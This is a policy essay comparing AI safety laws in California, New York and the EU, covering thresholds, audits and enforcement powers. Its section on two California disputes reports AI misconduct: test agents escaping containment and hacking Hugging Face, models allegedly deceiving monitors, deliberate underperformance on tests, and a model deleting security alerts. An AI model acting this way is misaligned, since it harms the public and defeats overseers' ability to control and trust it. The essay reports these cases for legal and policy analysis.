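Imagine two large frontier developers, Alder and Birch, whose models behave identically. Each company tests its model on the same 20 simulated attacks on corporate networks, and each model completes 13 without human help. In its framework, Alder sets the threshold at 10 attacks and promises to give any model that reaches it only to vetted customers. Birch makes the same promise in its framework but sets the threshold at 16. Both companies then release their models to everyone and publish accurate reports.

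Alder has broken its own framework and could owe up to $1 million, while Birch has complied, even though the two releases create the same danger. The only difference is that Alder made a stricter promise. If Alder had kept it, Alder's model would not be on open release, Birch's still would be, and neither company would be in breach.

Alder could also have avoided a violation by raising its threshold to 16 before the release and publishing a reason, such as that the easier attacks had proved a poor guide to real ones. Raising it afterwards would not have helped, because a new framework does not undo a breach of the old one and SB 53 gives companies no period to correct a violation. A well-advised company would therefore notice that every firm commitment adds legal risk, while a vague or lenient one adds very little.

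SB 53 leaves other law in place, so people harmed by Birch's model might still be able to sue for negligence, but only after the harm had happened. Publicity could act as a check sooner, since anyone could compare the two frameworks and ask Birch why its threshold is so high. The comparison is easy in this example because both companies use the same 20 attacks. It is much harder with real companies, which use different tests and different words.

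Public disclosure also has a mixed record so far. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. Even if the policy containing that commitment counted as Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the company could have complied with the law by publishing a justification for the change.

### How California lost its audits

Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047 from 2024, was much stricter. It would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and set auditing standards. Before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut it down. They would also have had to hire outside auditors, and the Attorney General could have requested unredacted records. Most importantly, the bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have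 applied that standard regardless of what the developer's own framework allowed.

The penalties were also larger. If a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, its developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

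Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, and wanted regulation to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he did not want to wait for a catastrophe, and he commissioned a group of experts to recommend an approach.

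Their work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. The report found transparency, the policy it is often associated with, insufficient on its own. In passages that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted that July, it argued that developers alone are "simply inadequate" at fully understanding the technology and its risks. It called third-party assessment "essential", partly because thousands of outsiders could look for problems that a company's own team would miss, and partly because outsiders have no commercial ties to the developer. The report also noted that people who commented on the draft worried that outside evaluation was immature and had few agreed standards.

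SB 53 was supposed to turn the report into law. In July 2025, Wiener agreed to add the missing audits at the committee's request. The committee compared relying on companies' self-assessments to letting students grade their own exams. From 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, and the auditor would have had to send a summary to the Attorney General. The delay of more than four years was meant to give the auditing industry time to grow.

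The auditor would have reported whether the company had substantially complied with its own framework, and which passages, if any, were too unclear to judge compliance. Reporting unclear passages would have pushed companies to write clearly, which SB 53 now does little to encourage. But the auditor would not have judged whether the thresholds were low enough. In the example above, Alder would have failed an audit and Birch would have passed.

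By early September, lawmakers had removed the audits from the bill. According to the committee's later analysis, they had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and made summaries of internal-use risk confidential. They also dropped the July version's requirements that a framework state what the developer would do at each threshold and how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments.

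The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected that a company could owe $1 million for a "possible paperwork error", and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also pointed out that the experts' report had warned against selecting companies by size, since small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. This is a fair objection, and it resembles Newsom's complaint about SB 1047. SB 53 still selects companies by computing power and adds a revenue test. Newsom found the bill acceptable after it dropped most of its demands on those companies.

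Anthropic supported the bill. It told the committee that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and that without such a law competition could tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. The law partly addresses this, because a company that quietly stops publishing its framework, or ignores it, now faces legal risk. But a company can still openly weaken its framework, and competitive pressure might lead it to do so.

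### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was scaled back in a similar way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

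The original Act prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York could have used that clause against Birch because the clause didn't depend on Birch's framework, but the amendments removed it. Cooley says the amendments also removed an annual audit. The final Act has no audit duty, although Illinois has since adopted one.

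The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), copies California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk almost word for word. Like California's law, it lets the developer set the thresholds and choose the tests. The two differ mostly in how much the state can find out and how quickly.

| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
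| What a framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office agrees to |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million after that |
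| Registration and fees | None | Both |
| Whistleblower protection specific to frontier AI | Yes | No |
| Power to make rules | Mainly to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports | Broad, including extra reporting requirements |

The power to make rules may be the most important of these. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and developers' fees will help pay for it. If the office finds frameworks too vague to compare, it could try to require more detailed disclosures without waiting for the legislature. Imposing a common threshold would be harder, because the Act refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer".

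### What the state receives and can check

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of internal-use risk. It must review the incident reports that developers send, and from 2027 it must publish anonymised totals every year. The Attorney General receives reports from whistleblowers and publishes similar totals. The Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

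SB 53 gives no state office the power to inspect a company, run its own evaluations or demand the unredacted version of a framework. Developers may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redaction as far as they can and keep the original for five years. The Attorney General could try to obtain the original in a lawsuit or through investigative powers under other laws, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation.

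That reason may well have to come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee at Birch could therefore report the danger even though Birch had broken no rule. But lawmakers removed contractors from this protection in September 2025, so outside testers and auditors, who might be the first to notice a problem, aren't covered.

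SB 53 also neither creates nor funds a technical team to check developers' claims. The Office of Emergency Services has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who previously researched frontier AI policy at Oxford. A specialist can spot a summary that doesn't make sense, but would need access to the model and the test to confirm that the model completed 13 of 20 attacks.

New York's office will have steadier funding, but Cooley lists no power to test models among the office's functions. Both states will mostly check one company document against another.

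### "Trust but verify"

The fullest defence of this approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It starts from the problem that AI changes too quickly for anyone to be sure which rules will work. Legislators may lock in bad policies if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the reasons behind them. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims, and later laws can draw on what everyone has learned.

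Several of the people involved have a stake in the idea. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the expert group whose report first proposed "trust but verify" for California, and he moved to Anthropic after finishing his work on the Carnegie report. Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has moved to OpenAI. Carnegie discloses both moves, and neither shows that the argument is wrong.

Trusting companies to choose the tests is reasonable, but SB 53 is much weaker on verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but the legislature removed the audits and did not replace them with a power of inspection. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and acknowledge some of its weaknesses. They think California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare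 for AI that fully automates AI research.

Better verification would not resolve the objection that SB 53 sets no standard for whether a plan is adequate. Even if state engineers had confirmed every number in Birch's report, Birch would still have complied with the law.

A standard of that kind wouldn't have to be technical. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both used "unreasonable risk", and courts already decide what is reasonable in negligence cases. But a developer might not know whether a release was legal until a judge ruled on it, perhaps years later and with hindsight, so Hochul's complaint about specificity has some merit. SB 53 gives companies more certainty, but only because it lets them choose the standard themselves.

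Defenders of the law can reply that a few years of disclosures will show the legislature where to set a proper standard. This is plausible for incidents, which developers have to report under common definitions. It is less convincing for thresholds, because each company will report results from its own tests against its own levels. A state that wants to compare two companies will first have to require them to run the same test.

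## Two disputes in California: GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face attack

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it over GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. Nine months later California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The attack came in July from AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) that OpenAI had lost control of during testing. The Midas Project based its accusation on the wording of OpenAI's own framework, while Bonta's suit cites laws much older than SB 53 that apply to any business.

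### What OpenAI had promised to do

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was also the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. It did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level hacking puzzles, and only slightly better at attacking flawed web applications (90% against 87%). It improved most in simulated attacks on computer networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts.

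OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones. The company therefore wasn't certain that the model had reached High, but it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule this out.

Most of those safeguards were against misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity. The Midas Project's accusation was about misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. According to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards to stop a model with High cyber capability from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.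 The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deploying the model.

OpenAI wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous and could be read as requiring the safeguards for any internal deployment (use of a model inside the company) once the model was High in cyber. The company said it had meant to require them only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

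| | Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the misalignment safeguards | High cyber ability | High cyber ability together with long-range autonomy |
| Whether GPT-5.3-Codex met the condition | Yes, because OpenAI treated it as High | No, because it had not shown long-range autonomy |
| What an outsider needs to check this | OpenAI's published classification | A measure of autonomy, which OpenAI had not settled |

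### Testing the two readings

The wording seems to favour the Midas Project's reading, since OpenAI conceded that people could naturally read it that way. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, Nolan reports. He and the Midas Project also objected to the timing. OpenAI had noticed the problem by the time it released the model, so it could have amended the framework first. Instead, it promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions.

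OpenAI's interpretation makes more sense as a safety policy than as a reading of the text. A model that is good at breaking into computers but loses track of its work after an hour would struggle to copy itself out of the company or quietly sabotage a research project. OpenAI may well have had this in mind when it drafted the framework and written something broader by mistake, but people outside the company can only go by what it published.

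If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI probably broke its framework. The company had been monitoring internal use of its Codex models for about five months, and it took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to be misaligned. But the monitoring did not work in real time, and OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to support a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

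If OpenAI's reading is correct, the dispute depends on how autonomous the model was, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

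The security company Irregular gave the model a set of challenges that required planning and carrying out attacks in several stages, and the model solved none of them. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes stopped early, often because it had given up or asked for hints against instructions, and the testers had to restart it. These results fit OpenAI's claim that the model could not yet reliably work alone for long periods.

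OpenAI said it lacked robust evaluations and thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line work. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the Safety Advisory Group and other internal experts had confirmed the conclusion. So OpenAI replaced a condition that outsiders could check, whether it had rated the model High, with one that depended on its staff's judgement.

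The company also handled doubt about the two abilities in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High cyber ability because it couldn't rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy on the grounds that it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had treated autonomy as cautiously as cyber ability, the safeguards might well have applied even on its own reading. A company that assumed its model had every ability it couldn't measure would have to treat almost any model as dangerous. But OpenAI did have some evidence of autonomy, and it could have explained why doubt about this ability should count in the model's favour.

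Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.3-Codex a sabotage score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model is unable to do. OpenAI had made that kind of argument about autonomy. Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests, so a poor result might not reflect its real ability. However, the sabotage tests were short tasks in which Apollo explicitly told the model to commit sabotage, and Apollo found low rates of covert deception overall.

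### Who decides what a firm's rule means

OpenAI was the first to interpret its rule, and its Safety Advisory Group supported that interpretation. Under SB 53 the company's view isn't final, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty in court, and the court would have to decide what the framework required. No court appears to have interpreted a safety framework yet, so it is unclear how much weight a judge would give to what a company says it meant.

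Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would help the state here. They are also reluctant to punish people who had no fair warning that their conduct was illegal, which would usually help the defendant. But this reluctance mainly protects people from unclear rules that someone else imposed on them, and OpenAI wrote the rule at issue here.

If a company's private intention determined what its framework meant, the state could hardly ever prove a breach that the company denied. Using the natural reading of the text instead would give other companies another reason to write their frameworks vaguely.

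SB 53 also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification, so it matters whether OpenAI's note changed the framework or only clarified it. If OpenAI always meant to require long-range autonomy, it changed nothing and only needed to explain itself. If the framework originally applied at High regardless of autonomy, the note removed a safeguard from some models, and OpenAI did this in a system card rather than by revising the framework. The state couldn't decide which of these happened without first settling what the original wording meant.

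The precautionary rating leaves another gap, because a company could argue that nobody has shown its model to be High and that its High safeguards are therefore voluntary. OpenAI didn't argue this about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the system card describes the rating as "activating the associated safeguards". A less cooperative company might, which would make every rating based on "cannot rule out" hard to enforce.

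OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation, so it is unclear whether the office opened one into GPT-5.3-Codex. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

### The attack on Hugging Face

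In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased one, in a supposedly isolated environment. Agents running on the models escaped, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The state says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents. OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

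OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated places to test them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored the agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

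The February dispute was partly about this kind of danger, because the safeguards the Midas Project wanted were meant to stop models with strong cyber abilities from acting against OpenAI's wishes inside the company. Nothing indicates that GPT-5.3-Codex took part in the attack, and nobody can say whether those safeguards would have prevented it. But by July it would have been much harder to argue that OpenAI's agents lacked long-range autonomy, since they had kept up a coordinated attack for more than two days.

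So the attack raises a question under SB 53 even if OpenAI's reading of its framework is correct. If OpenAI rated these models High or above in cyber and they had long-range autonomy, the framework, as OpenAI reads it, required misalignment safeguards for internal deployment. OpenAI might reply that a test isn't a deployment, which would be another disagreement about the meaning of a word OpenAI chose.

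### What California alleges

Bonta had opened an investigation into OpenAI by early September, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), in which the trade newsletter Shopifreaks relays reporting by Politico. In 2025 he had already approved OpenAI's restructuring and signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

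On 16 November the California Attorney General sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The central claim of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computer resources. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

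The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents got into code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases with sensitive health information. Some allegedly broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator-level access. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this figure counts losses of control reported by the company, not confirmed cyberattacks.

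Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of misleading the public with several assurances:

- that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight
- that it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products
- that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to prevent real-world damage.

The state says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing even when it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak. In this passage, the state cites that failure as evidence that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. It doesn't name the policies here, though the accusation sounds much like a claim that OpenAI broke its safety framework.

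It is unclear whether the suit also relies on SB 53. The caption names only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, and neither the opening paragraphs nor the accounts by Associated Press, NPR and IBTimes UK mention SB 53. However, the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and the state can usually base a claim under that provision on a breach of another law. The state could therefore rely on SB 53 even though the caption doesn't name it, if the court accepted that the state can enforce SB 53 in this way.

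### Was the attack foreseeable?

OpenAI called the attack unprecedented, and the state calls it predictable. Both could be right, because a company can foresee a kind of accident that has never happened before. OpenAI's earlier documents give the state's view some support. In February, OpenAI wrote that internal deployment was becoming a separate risk as models reached High capability in cybersecurity, and that it was working on stronger monitoring before more capable systems arrived.

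OpenAI had also seen GPT-5.3-Codex exploit weaknesses that the company had accidentally left in its test environment. This happened in two of the simulated attacks, and in one of them the model deleted security alerts it had set off. After OpenAI fixed the weakness, the model kept trying similar things without success. The model had been told to attack a simulated network, which is very different from attacking a real company without instructions, but the exercise showed that a model might use flaws its testers had missed.

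The same document could also help OpenAI. In it, the company publicly admitted in February that its internal monitoring could not reliably prevent harm, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI hid this weakness from everyone. A court would have to compare the admission with any assurances OpenAI gave elsewhere and consider whether ordinary customers would ever read a system card.

The state complains that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from experimental models. This is partly unavoidable, because a model trained to refuse hacking requests may score below its real ability in a cyber evaluation. A developer may need to switch off some protections to get an accurate result, which makes the test more dangerous. The state therefore has a better argument about containment and monitoring than about the missing refusals. By letting the developer choose its evaluations, SB 53 also lets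 it decide how much danger to create while running them.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions or goals. He added that it would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General.

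NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into computer systems without permission. This might help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI was careful enough, since a whole industry can be careless. The improvements since July matter more for what a judge should order now than for whether OpenAI acted properly before the attack.

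### Two kinds of proof

To win a case that OpenAI violated its own framework, the state has to show what the framework required and that OpenAI didn't do it. The advantage for a regulator of a framework the company wrote itself is that the state doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed, that the public was likely to be misled, or that OpenAI was careless. But if the framework permits what happened, or a court accepts OpenAI's reading of it, the case fails however dangerous the conduct was.

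Under general law OpenAI didn't write the standard, but the state has to prove more about what happened.

| | Breach of framework (SB 53) | Misleading statements (Unfair Competition Law) | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | OpenAI failed to do what its framework required | OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public | OpenAI's conduct unreasonably harmed or endangered a considerable number of people |
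| Whether following the framework is a defence | Yes | Not if OpenAI's statements were still misleading | No, though it may be evidence of reasonable care |
| What a court can impose | Up to $1 million per violation | Court orders, repayment and civil penalties | An order to end the nuisance |

The claim about misleading statements still depends partly on what OpenAI said, because a company that promises less makes fewer statements that could be misleading. For the public nuisance claim, IBTimes UK reports that the state argues unsafe testing exposes companies, public bodies and people online to more danger than its benefits to society can justify. A judge could accept that argument even if OpenAI had never published a framework. In the earlier example of two developers with the same model, setting a high threshold and keeping to it would not alone protect Birch from such a claim.

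However, the state would need to show a real effect on the public, which could be difficult because the known attacks hit particular companies and institutions. Bonta's office argues that almost any product or service that relies on a computer or the internet could be at risk next time. OpenAI could answer that a possible future attack isn't a nuisance today, especially if it has fixed the problems. That answer becomes weaker if the state can document more incidents, particularly since July.

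The penalty is only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, but the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). Counting each of the 700 agents instead, also for both defendants, would give $3.5 million. If the court counted each person who received a misleading statement, a million recipients would give $5 billion. These totals are only illustrations, and it is unclear which method a court would use.

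A court order could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. The state wants the court to make the company introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. If the state won, a judge could set a testing standard that no AI company had written for itself, although the order would bind only OpenAI. The judge would need expert help to decide what counts as secure.

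### What the state could not obtain

California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. His complaint says the company responded to his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that gave only high-level descriptions of selected incidents. The state says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

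If the state's account is accurate, the state learned that OpenAI had lost control more than 80 times but not what happened in most of those cases. According to NPR, the number is higher than what OpenAI had disclosed publicly and what outside researchers had found. Without the details, the state cannot tell how many cases were trivial, how many had the same cause or whether OpenAI's fixes worked.

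SB 53's incident reports might not have filled this gap. The 80 escapes hurt nobody, so OpenAI would not have had to report them as losses of control. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive their monitors. This might count as a reportable incident, but OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the alleged attempts had increased catastrophic risk enough to require a report.

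The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the records, because a judge can order a defendant to hand over relevant evidence. This could take months, and OpenAI can contest each request. On 22 November Bonta repeated in his weekly newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By then he had been investigating for more than two months, and his office still said it did not know the full extent of the violations.

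## The European Union: thresholds chosen by the provider, powers held by the Commission

The European Commission can demand a developer's internal records, run its own tests on a model and restrict the model's sale, powers that California's Attorney General had to go to court to seek. But developers in the EU choose their own dangerous-capability thresholds, much as they do under California's SB 53, and EU law doesn't say how high a threshold can be.

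### The Act, the Code and the AI Office

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts extra duties on providers, the companies that supply models, if their models pose systemic risk. This means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists providers' four duties under Article 55: evaluating their models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. Besides models above the Act's 10^25-operation line, the European Commission can designate others as posing systemic risk, on grounds such as their capabilities or number of users.

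Article 55 doesn't explain how to assess a systemic risk or what level of it is unacceptable. Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which the Commission released in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign, but it still has to comply with the Act.

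The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, which took effect on 2 August 2025. Its power to enforce them began a year later. For models already on the market before August 2025, that power starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### From a list of risks to a release

A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must then complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market.

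The assessment starts by identifying risks. Every signatory must cover four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also search for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and describe how each one could lead to harm.

This list limits which risks developers can leave out, a choice they otherwise make alone. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. But both companies signed the Code, so the frameworks they give the AI Office need thresholds for both risks.

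The Code calls thresholds "systemic risk tiers". The provider must define them in terms of what a model can do, though it can add other measures such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The provider must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. A provider that writes only "we will act if a model becomes too dangerous" would fail these requirements, but one that sets a precise and very high tier could pass most of them.

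Next, the provider evaluates the model. Its tests must be at least "state of the art" and include some open-ended exploration, because a fixed list of questions can miss unexpected abilities. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. They also need enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The provider then estimates the probability and severity of harm, but it can express the estimate in words such as "moderate" instead of a number.

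The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be, which is understandable because Anthropic found its own hard to measure. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

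Finally, the provider sends the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release. It can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim version and the Office agrees that it is acting in good faith. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would make that justification fail. It must also include all relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can ask for many more samples, which could help it notice, for example, that a model scored badly only because the test software kept crashing.

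| Decision | What the Code requires | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count | Four named risks and a search for others | Which other risks are systemic |
| Where the threshold lies | Measurable tiers based on capability, with a justification | The level of each tier |
| Which test | State-of-the-art evaluations and strong elicitation | The particular tests and how to score them |
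| Who judges the result | Outside evaluators take part, unless an exemption applies | Which evaluators to use, and whether the risk is acceptable |
| What follows | No release or further development while the risk is unacceptable | Which safeguards would make it acceptable |

The Code mostly follows *From Principles to Rules*, with abstract requirements on thresholds and more specific ones on reporting. This is perhaps unsurprising, since Markus Anderljung co-wrote the paper and was a vice-chair of a group that drafted the Code.

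Its incident rules require a company to send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone was hurt. The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this limit for reducing outside scrutiny.

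### When outsiders have to test the model

The Code requires signatories to bring in qualified external evaluators for each systemic risk, in addition to their own testers. The evaluators must be independent of the company in finances, operations and management, and the company must give them adequate access, information and time. But the company selects them, and there are two exemptions.

One exemption applies if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started searching early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption is reasonable while there are few good evaluators. A company could search half-heartedly in order to use it, though it has to explain to the AI Office how it met the conditions.

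The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment, or have been on the market before the Code came out, and the company must know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm
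- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk
- no known difference, such as weaker safeguards, makes the new model materially riskier.

Suppose a developer called Cedar has a model that scores 70% and 55% on two cyber benchmarks, and outside evaluators have tested it. (The numbers are invented.) Cedar makes a cheaper version with the same safeguards and tools that scores 69% and 52%. Cedar can probably release this version without new external cyber tests. If Cedar also lets the cheaper model work unattended for days, this exemption from testing may not apply despite its lower scores, because the model could cause harm in a new way. Cedar has to repeat the comparison for each risk, so it might need outside evaluators for manipulation but not for cyber.

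The exemption makes sense because good evaluators are scarce and would otherwise waste time on a slightly worse copy of a model they already know. A company also can't use it for a new model that is clearly more capable than anything it has released. OpenAI could hardly have used it for Astra's cyber abilities, since the company had never rated a model Critical before.

Small improvements are more of a problem because Cedar's new model can become the reference for the next one once it has been through the rest of the assessment and the AI Office has its report. If Cedar released ten more models, each scoring half a point higher than the last, the final one would score 5 points higher without any new external test. The Code requires companies to leave a wide safety margin for uncertainty, but it doesn't expressly require them to compare each model with the last one tested externally.

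### What the Commission can demand

In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* set out the Commission's main powers. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to judge compliance. The provider risks a fine if its answer is wrong, incomplete or misleading. If Bonta had held this power, he could have fined OpenAI for an incomplete answer without going to court first.

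Under Article 92, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model after consulting the AI Board, a committee of member states. It can do this to judge compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. It can also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging, so that the provider can't watch how the Commission tests the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation took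 effect on 10 August 2026.

Article 93 lets the Commission request safeguards for a model, or restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also make a provider's promises legally binding. In an emergency, it can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings, provided there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

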